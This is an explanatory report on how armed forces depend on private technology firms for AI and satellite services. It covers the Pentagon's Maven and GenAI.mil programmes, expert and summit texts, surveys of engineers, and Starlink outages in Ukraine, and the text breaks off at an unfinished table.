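# Militaries' dependence on private technology firms for AI capabilities

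## What armed forces buy from technology firms and how they came to rely on them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone and satellite footage, pick out targets, plan supplies and draft documents. They get much of it from private technology companies, increasingly as a service, where the company maintains the software and the military pays for access. Most of the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), but concern about this arrangement extends beyond the United States. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Netherlands launched, warned about it in September 2025.

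Dependence here means a military's reliance on a supplier whose service it could not do without or replace in the time an operation allows. This differs from ordinary purchasing. Artillery shells already in the depot still fire if the factory closes, but a rented AI model or a satellite connection works only while the supplier keeps providing it. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a fighter jet also needs its maker's spare parts and software updates. But a jet without that support gets worse over weeks or months, while a service can stop the same day.

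### What the military holds at each layer

An AI system in military use sits on several layers, often from different companies.

| Layer | Current suppliers | What the military holds | What a supplier could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Ownership of the chips in its own machines | Delay or refuse new deliveries |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Its own data, and paid access to servers | Change or suspend the service |
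| Foundation models | Google, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Paid access | Alter the model, forbid some uses, withdraw it |
| Data and targeting platforms | Palantir | Its own data, and a licence for the software | Stop updates and support, or decline to renew |
| Satellite links | SpaceX (Starlink) | Terminals, and a subscription | Limit where terminals connect, or cut them off |

The last column lists what lies within a supplier's technical or commercial reach. A contract may forbid some of it.

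Chips are the purchase most like a shell, because a processor in a military's own server room keeps running whatever its designer decides. The difficulty is getting enough of them in the right place. James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon has therefore asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a set of government-owned data centres run by contractors. Joshua Marcuse argues for the opposite course in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. He thinks defence demand will far exceed anything the government can build, and wants the Pentagon to find secure ways of using ordinary commercial data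 centres. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which stands to gain from this approach, though Pentagon officials describe the same shortage.

Cloud computing is storage and processing on servers that customers reach over a network. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. MeriTalk, a trade publication, put orders under the contract at more than $3 billion and reported plans for a successor open to more providers. Even with four suppliers, a military that has built its systems around one company's tools may have to rebuild them to switch to another, a situation known as vendor lock-in. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*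 that lock-in has already left parts of the US military with little room to move to better or more secure alternatives.

Armed forces rely on renting most for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff use commercial models, at first only Google's Gemini. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's statement in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million did so nearly every day. When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built in house. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher official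 figure from the same week as Mazol's. People were already citing the 1.7 million figure in mid-August, so it may have been out of date.

These numbers measure the service's popularity, not how much the military depends on it. GenAI.mil mostly helps with office work, and an officer who loses Gemini for an afternoon can draft a memo with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the chatbot was coming to the portal, but the Pentagon added it, along with xAI's Grok, only at the end of August. Adding a willing supplier to an unclassified office tool took half a year, so replacing one on a secret network in the middle of a campaign looks hard.

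A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it. In May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day. Marcuse counts this as a breakthrough, since vendors used to give the government new versions late or charge extra for them. Simultaneous release also ties military tools more closely to a company's schedule. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, has reported that an update crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and that this increased the administration's fears about who controls the technology. This is a single outlet's account, but it is plausible that an update could cause such a failure. Open-weight models avoid this problem because users can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot alter or recall those copies.

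The main data and targeting platform is Palantir's command software, the Maven Smart System. Accounts of who owns it conflict. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the software, which was developed with public money, and licenses it to the US military and allies. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps message of October 2026 describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to the department. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, introduced it in March as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product".

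The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the government owns the data and perhaps its own installation, while Palantir owns the underlying code. The code matters more for dependence, because the government could keep all its data and still be unable to run the system without the company. Procurement records also suggest dependence. HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract data, lists a January 2026 order for the system worth up to $3.2 million. The Army placed the order without competition, saying that only one company could supply it.

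Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is not itself AI, but it carries the data that AI-enabled operations need, such as drone video sent to analysis software and commands sent back to the drone. Where cables and radio masts are missing or destroyed, a satellite terminal may be the only link. Even an army that owns thousands of terminals can't use them if the company stops serving them or blocks them in a certain area, a possibility that Ukraine's forces have had to reckon with since 2022. SpaceX now also supplies the Pentagon with a foundation model, Grok, so the same company provides both connectivity and AI.

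### From government direction to a commercial AI industry

During the Second World War the US government bought from private factories, but its planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages, as Toh and Mullins recount. Defence money later funded much of the early electronics industry. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) traces Silicon Valley to firms such as Fairchild Semiconductor, which made silicon chips under defence contracts after 1957, and credits the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with funding the foundations of computing and the internet.

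From the end of the 1970s the American government increasingly outsourced the development of military technology, expecting competition between companies to bring faster and cheaper innovation. It also gave up much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen contractors' executives to expect lasting cuts in defence spending, after a Pentagon dinner since nicknamed the Last Supper. Competition dwindled as mergers reduced more than 75 defence firms to five over two decades.

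Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, dates a split between commercial innovation and defence to that dinner. He wants the Pentagon to buy faster and with fewer rules, a change from which Palantir would profit. Toh and Mullins, by contrast, see the industry's consolidation as a failure of outsourcing. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, above all in the data systems that models learn from, while still buying commercial products where that saves money. The history doesn't show which side is right, because outsourcing, budget cuts and mergers overlapped, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then absorbed much of the money that might have gone into new technology.

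The Pentagon no longer leads investment in advanced software, according to *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, a RAND study by Voss and Ryseff (2022). Large software companies that earn most of their revenue outside defence employ most of the AI talent and provide most of the capital. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion in Pentagon money for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, out of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. A company with hundreds of millions of civilian users can afford to refuse military orders, which contractors that depend on those orders can seldom do.

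### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to have AI make a first pass over drone and satellite imagery, because it had far more footage than people to watch it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate that the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator, gave the center in 2022: a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from the company's satellites. Google was the project's main industrial partner until 2018, when it pulled out after thousands of its employees protested.

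Project Maven continued after Google withdrew on grounds of conscience, the first time a large AI supplier had done so. Palantir took over Google's contract, and Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai also worked on Maven. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who conceived and led the project, had already helped bring Palantir's data software to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks, according to Lawfare. Maven was still a pilot programme when Google left, which must have made Google easier to replace.

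The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map (179 sources at US Central Command in 2024). Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. The user can then compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. Large language models, added later, let users ask questions about the data in plain English and request possible courses of action.

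The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Palantir's Maven system in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025). Maven had about 20,000 users then, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US war with Iran had begun. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget, and to move its contracts under an Army enterprise agreement. The Army's agreement with Palantir allows purchases of up to $10 billion over as long as ten years, though the Army stresses that this is a maximum and does not commit it to buy anything.

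The best evidence that the military depends on Maven in the strict sense is what the system has replaced. CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley credits the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. These figures measure speed and don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. But if they are even roughly correct, the military no longer has the staff it would need to go back to the old method. Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon has fewer systems to fall back on as it retires them.

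Stanley presents renting software as a deliberate choice. He said the Pentagon used to be wary of software as a service but now prefers to pay for a licence and leave development to the vendor. This can leave it reliant on its supplier's suppliers. Palantir, for example, built its language tools for Maven around Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and few people outside the field had reason to notice until the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026.

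### How far the dependence is mutual

Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, accepts that the US government increasingly depends on private firms for models, cloud services, chips and talent, but prefers to call the relationship "strategic interdependence". He told Medill on the Hill, a student news service, that governments still set missions, fund research, shape regulation and decide how to deploy the technology. Palantir, for example, needs the government as a customer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the company's first profits, in 2022, to a surge in military work.

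The description is accurate but incomplete. A legislature needs months or years to rewrite procurement law or cut a budget, while a supplier can change or suspend a service in an afternoon. Government money also gives less leverage over Google than over Palantir. And the firms have some influence over the rules that are supposed to bind them. The nine companies in the Bulletin's analysis raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, though this is still much less than the five big traditional contractors spend. Deciding how to deploy a system also requires knowing how it works, and Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to test and monitor proprietary software.

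Lee's account fits the US government better than it fits other governments. NATO allies also use the Maven Smart System, and Stanley says that allies often lack the resources, experience and scale of the United States. A European defence ministry that licenses Palantir's software sets its own missions, but it is a smaller customer than the Pentagon and has no say in the American laws that govern the company.

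## What expert reports and surveys say about the dependence

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) discusses reliance on foreign powers and private firms together, in a short passage headed "AI and dependencies". The commissioners first warn that the gap between states that have data, money and skilled people and states that lack them could lead to "clientelism" or even "digital neo-imperialism". They then write that private firms increasingly control the large datasets, advanced models and cloud infrastructure behind AI, and that the role of such firms in military AI "raises questions about the erosion of traditional state authority and sovereignty".

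Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Its 17 other members include AI researchers, international lawyers and scholars of war, and 31 further experts advised them. They met in five regions of the world from July 2024 and collected outside comments in two rounds in 2025. Those the commission thanks for comments include the defence ministries of Kenya, Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, South Korea and Singapore, the Red Cross and several research bodies, but no company that supplies AI.

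A process like this shows what well-informed people think deserves attention, but it can't measure how dependent any army is, and the commissioners don't try to. They cite a single article, by Hazrat Usman and colleagues (2023), for the point about sovereignty, and a book by Denise Garcia, who is herself a commissioner, for the point about clientelism. The passage has no example of a military that lost a service and no estimate of how long a replacement would take. The commissioners ask elsewhere that discussion of AI's risks be evidence-based, and the passage has little evidence by that standard, though it may well be right.

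The commission notes that under international law, a state is responsible for breaches by its own forces, and commanders and operators can face criminal charges, but companies bear no direct liability. If an army struck a hospital because a rented model had mislabelled it, the state would be responsible under international law, while the company would be liable, if at all, under its contract and national law. Governments therefore have a serious reason to want control over the models they rent, which they may be unable to inspect.

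The specific guidance for states and industry in the commission's September 2025 report doesn't cover what to do when a supplier withdraws. The nearest advice to militaries is to plan early for decommissioning, and it reads as though the military will always choose the timing. The guidance doesn't mention notice periods, backup suppliers or the right to keep running the last version of a model. This omission is surprising because Ukraine's forces had by then been dealing with the problem for three years.

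Firms and ministries could both cite the guidance on the opposite worry, that a military may remove a firm's limits. The commissioners ask companies to build safeguards so that their systems "cannot be repurposed for unlawful uses or in inappropriate contexts". "Inappropriate" is wider than "unlawful", so a firm could cite this line to defend its use restrictions, though the commissioners leave open who decides what is inappropriate. They also write that only sovereign governments can build the institutions needed to manage military AI, which a ministry could cite if it wants "any lawful use" terms.

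### The summit texts

The commission grew out of the REAIM summits, where governments negotiate shared principles for military AI. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action that 58 states endorsed. According to GC REAIM, the Call to Action outlined the technology's risks and opportunities. The second summit, in Seoul, produced a Blueprint for Action that 63 states endorsed.

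The Seoul text (REAIM, 2024) treats industry mainly as an invited participant. It invites companies, alongside universities and civil society, to take part "as appropriate" in work on legal reviews and confidence-building measures, and welcomes their support for the document. It also stresses that efforts on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, a position that serves suppliers' interests.

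REAIM's 2026 document, *Pathways to Action*, has a section on engagement with industry, academia and civil society. It asks governments to raise awareness of the summit principles among their national industries and invites companies to address design problems in human-machine interaction. It leaves future summit hosts to work with industry on turning the principles into practical guidance. The document takes note of *Responsible by Design* and highlights its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance and oversight, but not its passage on dependencies. It lists no endorsing states, so there is no number to compare with the earlier 58 and 63.

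None of the three texts is binding. The Seoul and 2026 documents "invite" states and companies to act, and neither mentions militaries' reliance on their suppliers. Diplomats focused mostly on how armed forces would use AI, and seem to have assumed that they would have access to it.

### Turning principles into contract terms

Contracts bind suppliers, unlike texts agreed at summits. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states should use procurement to put their principles into effect.

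They reviewed public statements, policy documents and earlier research, held a closed workshop, and interviewed an unstated number of procurement officials and other specialists. They thank participants from governments, think tanks and academia, so the suppliers' views appear to come mostly from published material, such as evidence that Palantir and Anduril, a weapons start-up, gave to a British parliamentary committee. Canada's defence department and the Dutch defence ministry paid for the study. Boulanin sat on GC REAIM's expert advisory group, and Goussac commented on the commission's work before it was published, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

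A typical military purchase, in their account, has six phases:

1. The military assesses what its operations require.
2. It specifies the technical requirements.
3. It explores possible suppliers and invites bids.
4. It evaluates the bids, negotiates and chooses.
5. It manages the contract and the delivery.
6. It reviews the result.

Traditional procurement follows a sequence of phases and assumes a finished product, such as a tank, that the buyer can test and certify before accepting it. With AI, the phases tend to overlap and repeat, especially when the military buys "AI as a service" and the supplier keeps updating the product, usually through the cloud. If the supplier changes the model after testing, the earlier tests were of a version the military no longer uses.

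Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. The protocol doesn't define "new", so it is unclear whether an updated AI model needs another review. Many AI tools may not require review at all, because the article covers only a "weapon, means or method of warfare".

The study's most useful advice on dependence is that states should keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. Goussac and Boulanin write that states cannot simply accept assurances about a system's reliability, fairness or predictability. A ministry can employ its own experts or hire trusted outside evaluators. Britain's defence ministry has partly done this with its AI Model Arena, which it developed with Advai, a British AI company. The pilot, launched in November 2025, compares models against the ministry's own benchmarks.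 A small country that can't afford its own laboratory may end up relying on one private firm to judge another, but that is still better than relying only on the seller's claims.

Expert reports also warn about working too closely with suppliers. Several governments now talk to companies early and continuously, hoping to match needs to products faster. These talks can force officials to explain why they want AI and whether something simpler would do. They can also let the industry shape the military's requirements, which raises the risk of vendor lock-in.

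Testing can show whether a system works, but not whether the supplier will still provide it next year. Goussac and Boulanin don't discuss the possibility that a supplier might withdraw its system, but they describe contracting as the stage that settles what the supplier must deliver and who is accountable for which failures. The contract could also require a notice period or give the military the right to keep running a copy of the model. Whether a company would agree to such terms depends on how much it wants the business.

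The study is narrower than its title suggests because it covers AI in military operations but not logistics, personnel management or other support work, which excludes much of what Pentagon staff do on GenAI.mil. Its three national cases (Ukraine, the United States and Britain) are illustrations, and the authors say they don't represent global practice. The authors also found it hard to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases apply their own commitments on responsible AI, so the study's recommendations to governments are stronger than its account of current practice.

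### RAND's earlier studies of the Pentagon

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of AI and the Pentagon's competitiveness in the field. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was then the office meant to spread AI through the Pentagon, and its head, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, asked the research organisation RAND for an independent assessment. RAND's report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), draws on 102 interviews: 59 in the Pentagon, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. It also draws on six historical case studies and a non-public review of the Pentagon's AI investments.

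Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues judged the Pentagon "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions they examined: organisation, advancement (research and testing), adoption, innovation, data and talent. The Pentagon's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics, for instance, and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center lacked the authority and money to do its job. In a 2021 research brief, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, they more bluntly called the department "poorly positioned".

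Their discussion of commercial industry was mostly about how the Pentagon could get more out of it. They interviewed companies to learn best practices. They observed that developers had optimised existing algorithms for commercial rather than military uses, and that the Pentagon was competing for staff in a very tight job market. They thought the Pentagon's own practices might be making it harder to bring in outside innovation. They recommended working closely with industry and academia on testing, releasing some military datasets to outside developers, and increasing "permeability" to give the Pentagon better access to talent.

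The study examined how well the Pentagon could build or acquire AI and keep it running at scale. Neither its summary nor the brief lists a supplier's refusal or withdrawal among the Pentagon's problems, although Google had left Project Maven only the year before. The study is therefore not an early warning about dependence, but the omission is not evidence that no such problem existed.

Interviews suit this kind of question because people inside a bureaucracy usually know what is blocking them, but interviews are weaker evidence of how common or serious a problem is. The Center also had a stake in the study, which it paid for and which concluded that the Center needed more authority and resources. Still, the team's rough forecast has held up. The team expected AI that supports missions, such as Project Maven, to reach large-scale use five to ten years after 2019, and the Maven Smart System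 passed 100,000 users in the seventh year.

In a later RAND study, Voss and Ryseff examined the common belief that the Pentagon and Silicon Valley are too different to work together. They compared the language of official documents from both sides on five types of organisational culture. The two sides differed most on "sense of duty" and also differed widely on hierarchy. They were closest on "clan" culture, which values loyalty and teamwork, and fairly close on "adhocracy", which values experiment and flexibility.

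The gap in sense of duty does not show that technology firms would abandon the military in a crisis, because official documents record the values that leaders want their members to hold. A company may never mention duty in its handbook yet honour every contract it signs.

### What software engineers told the surveys

Two surveys asked people who build the software about the issue. In 2019, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed professionals with AI skills at US-based AI companies and got 164 responses. In 2021, RAND surveyed software engineers who had graduated from top-ranked computer science universities or worked at large Silicon Valley companies or defence contractors, and got 1,178 responses. CSET later compared the two surveys and reported response rates of 1.4% for its own and 1.1% for RAND's.

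In CSET's survey, 38% of respondents were positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40% were neutral. They were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than battlefield ones. Causing harm was the most convincing reason to refuse Pentagon-funded work for 59% of respondents. The second most common concern was a lack of say over matters such as a project's objectives and the publication of results. Most of RAND's respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, including optimising battlefield supply chains and intercepting unmanned weapons. They objected mainly to uses involving lethal force. AI that kills without human supervision made 71% uncomfortable, and AI that recommends lethal force to a human decision-maker also caused significant concern.

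The surveys' low response rates are a bigger problem than their sample sizes. About 99 in 100 of the people asked did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger feelings about the military, in either direction. The margins of error, about three percentage points for RAND's survey and seven or eight for CSET's, don't account for this because they assume that respondents were a random selection of those asked.

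RAND's 71% could be well off if engineers who are uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal AI were more or less likely to reply than others. If their true share is *p* and they are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey will find a share of *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). If *k* is 2, a finding of 71% corresponds to a true share of only 55%. If *k* is one half, the true share is 83%. A *k* of 2 requires only that 1.4% of the uncomfortable engineers reply, compared with 0.7% of the rest.

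RAND's finding holds under this test because a majority is uncomfortable in both cases. CSET's finding that 38% of people are positive about Pentagon work is less robust, since under the same assumptions the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 55%. The broad agreement between the two surveys is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because the kind of person who ignores one survey about military work probably ignores the other.

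CSET points out that RAND asked how comfortable people were, while CSET's survey asked what they would be willing to work on. CSET regards willingness as a measure of behaviour, but ticking a box on a survey is much easier than turning down a project or resigning. Both surveys also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the foundation models that the Pentagon now rents, so they are poor guides to what staff at today's AI companies think.

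Even a perfect survey of engineers would leave much of the question unanswered, because executives decide whether to sell to the military and on what terms. Staff can influence those decisions, but their average opinion may matter little. A determined minority may be enough if its members are hard to replace, and both surveys found a few respondents with extreme views on military work. The thousands of employees who protested against Project Maven influenced Google even though they were a minority of its workforce.

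The pattern of objections is probably more informative than the percentages. Respondents in both surveys distinguished between uses, and few rejected all military work. If companies respond to the same concerns, a military is more likely to encounter a supplier that forbids particular uses than one that refuses to work with it.

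## Wartime cases: Starlink in Ukraine and other restricted services

Ukraine's armed forces have used Starlink since the first week of Russia's full-scale invasion and have lost part of the service several times during operations. No other military's dependence on a private supplier has produced as much public evidence, though the quality of that evidence varies widely between episodes.

### How Ukraine came to rely on Starlink

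On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied ten hours later that the service was active, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. SpaceX had been discussing Starlink for Ukraine with the US government before the war, according to documents that Reuters reviewed for an investigation published in July 2025.

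Units use the terminals mainly to share live video. A reconnaissance drone films a target, Starlink carries the footage to a command post, and artillery crews correct their fire as they watch. In *Tethered to Starlink* (2026), Kuragina cites an artilleryman whose unit could use this method to find a target and open fire within three to five minutes. The Washington Post reported in 2023, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes, that soldiers also rely on the connection for group chats about enemy positions and for apps that help aim howitzers.

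One soldier told the Post that without Starlink, units would fall back on radio and soldiers might have to leave cover to pass on messages, so more of them would be killed or wounded. Another, a deputy battalion commander, said losing it "wouldn't be the end of the world" but would make his troops much less effective. Ukraine had about 42,000 terminals at the time. Kuragina puts the number at about 200,000 by autumn 2025, including civilian ones, and only half had come through official channels.

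The United States, Poland and other donors had paid for about 85% of Ukraine's Starlink terminals and 30% of the connectivity by the autumn of 2022, according to SpaceX figures cited in the Belfer Center's *Starlink and the Russia-Ukraine War*. SpaceX then asked the Pentagon to take over the bill, which it estimated at almost $400 million for the following year. The Pentagon signed an agreement in mid-2023, and Poland pays the subscriptions for about 25,000 terminals. Ukraine therefore gets much of its service under contracts that other governments signed, so it probably has few contractual rights to enforce when the service changes.

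### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian sea drones could not attack Russian warships in Crimea because Starlink did not work near the peninsula. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it there. Isaacson then conceded that his account was wrong. The Washington Post corrected its article to say that Musk had never enabled service within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

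Musk told Isaacson that agreeing to provide Starlink coverage in Crimea would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". His refusal decided whether an operation could go ahead, but it did not take away a service that Ukraine's forces already had. This case is therefore weak evidence that a supplier will cut off a customer during a battle.

The reported shutdown around Kherson is much stronger evidence, if Reuters' account is right. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that around 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. All three believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior US officials shared.

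A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that the blackout stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but didn't say what was wrong with it. Musk had written in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing".

The outage is well established. Two witnesses described it under their own names, although one remembered it lasting several hours and the other several days, perhaps because they were in different places. Three anonymous sources agree that Musk gave the order, which makes it likely but not certain. The claim that the outage caused the failure at Beryslav is the least certain, since only two unnamed people made it and an encirclement can fail for many reasons.

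### Drone limits, an outage and a register of terminals

In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. She did not describe the steps, and Reuters could not establish whether the Kherson shutdown was one of them. The Belfer Center pointed out that SpaceX had by then tolerated offensive use for almost a year. Fedorov said soon after Shotwell's remarks that all terminals in Ukraine were working properly. Ukraine later fitted Starlink antennas to bomber drones and sea drones, so the restriction evidently did not stop it from using Starlink to attack.

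SpaceX also built a military version, Starshield. It uses the same satellites, but SpaceX sells it under government contracts, mainly to the Pentagon. In December 2024 it emerged that the Pentagon had paid to connect 2,500 terminals in Ukraine to Starshield, on top of an earlier 500.

In July 2025 a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander wrote that it was down "across the entire front" and reported about two and a half hours later that it was back. During the outage, troops were as badly off as if someone had cut the service deliberately.

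The next restriction helped Ukraine. Russian troops had been importing terminals through third countries, and by late 2025 they were mounting them on drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* explains the response, a "whitelist" on which soldiers, businesses and civilians had to register their terminals. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off the unregistered ones. It also began disconnecting terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*

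Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian units had "lost all control" and had stopped assaults in many places (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*). He had an obvious interest in describing the effect as severe. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, was more cautious, writing that the Starlink cut-off had contributed to worse Russian communications. Kolomychenko expected "inconvenience and inefficiency" but no collapse, because Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cable. Ukrainian forces also had problems, but Beskrestnov said these affected only units that had not registered in time.

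The register may also have made Ukraine more dependent on the US government. Ukrainian drones could still fly fast because their terminals had access to Starshield, as Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains. Starshield is the part of the network over which the US government has the most say.

### The speed caps of October and November 2026

On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, said Ukraine's forces had received no warning, according to *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. One corps cancelled missions after its drones, flying at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. Meduza reported that the threshold fell to 60–80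 kilometres per hour the next day and then rose again.

Oko Gora, a project that tracks the war from open sources, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than its daily average for the previous month. The drop fits what drone operators described, though one day's count can be low by chance or because footage appears late. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Service returned on 24 October.

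There are three accounts of who was responsible:

- **The White House.** Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reported. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president". The White House did not say whether anyone else there had made one.
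- **Musk.** The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the slowdown and had discussed it beforehand with President Donald Trump. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to its own *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026).
- **SpaceX's terms of service.** On 24 October Musk wrote that Ukraine had violated them by using Starlink for offensive strikes and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole", as Novelly and Demarest (2026) recount in *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives*. On 15 October he had written that the US military and the president decide any limits on Starshield.

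The White House and Musk may both have been involved, since an official could have asked and Musk could have passed the order on. The terms of service are the least convincing explanation, because Ukraine had been using the network for attacks for years and service came back the same day Musk gave this reason.

The timing points to government pressure. Five days before the cap, American negotiators had told Ukraine that they were frustrated by its strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high energy prices. Starlink doesn't work inside Russia, and the drones that hit refineries use other links, so the cap could not have stopped those strikes directly. It could only penalize Ukraine for ignoring Washington. But nobody has published the order, and every source for it is anonymous.

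The speed cap returned in November. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the limit of 161 kilometres per hour (100 miles per hour) applied along the whole front and in occupied territory, and that it had caused interceptor drones to miss Russian jet-powered drones, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026). SpaceX blamed technical problems, RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* reported. A random fault would be unlikely to produce a limit of exactly 100 miles per hour, but a mistake that restored October's settings might. US senators have demanded to know who ordered the limits, Bellini (2026) reported in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*.

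### Microsoft in Israel and satellite images for Ukraine

Microsoft restricted a military customer much more openly. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review with an outside law firm and said that its terms of service prohibit such use. In late September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

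Smith wrote that the reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's business records, not the customer's data, and had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit seems to have moved the data within days of the Guardian's article, well before the cut-off, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, the unit was a Microsoft customer but was not dependent on the company in the strict sense. The episode suggests that one company's use restrictions may only move the work to a competitor.

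In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a government portal through which Washington shared satellite images bought from American companies. Maxar, one of those companies, confirmed that the government had made the decision. The suspension was part of a wider pause in American support after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled at the White House, and it ended within about a week. Maxar's satellites kept working throughout, but the company could not have kept the portal open even if it had promised Ukraine access.

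### Four causes of lost service

| Case | Who decided | Ground | Notice | Effect | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
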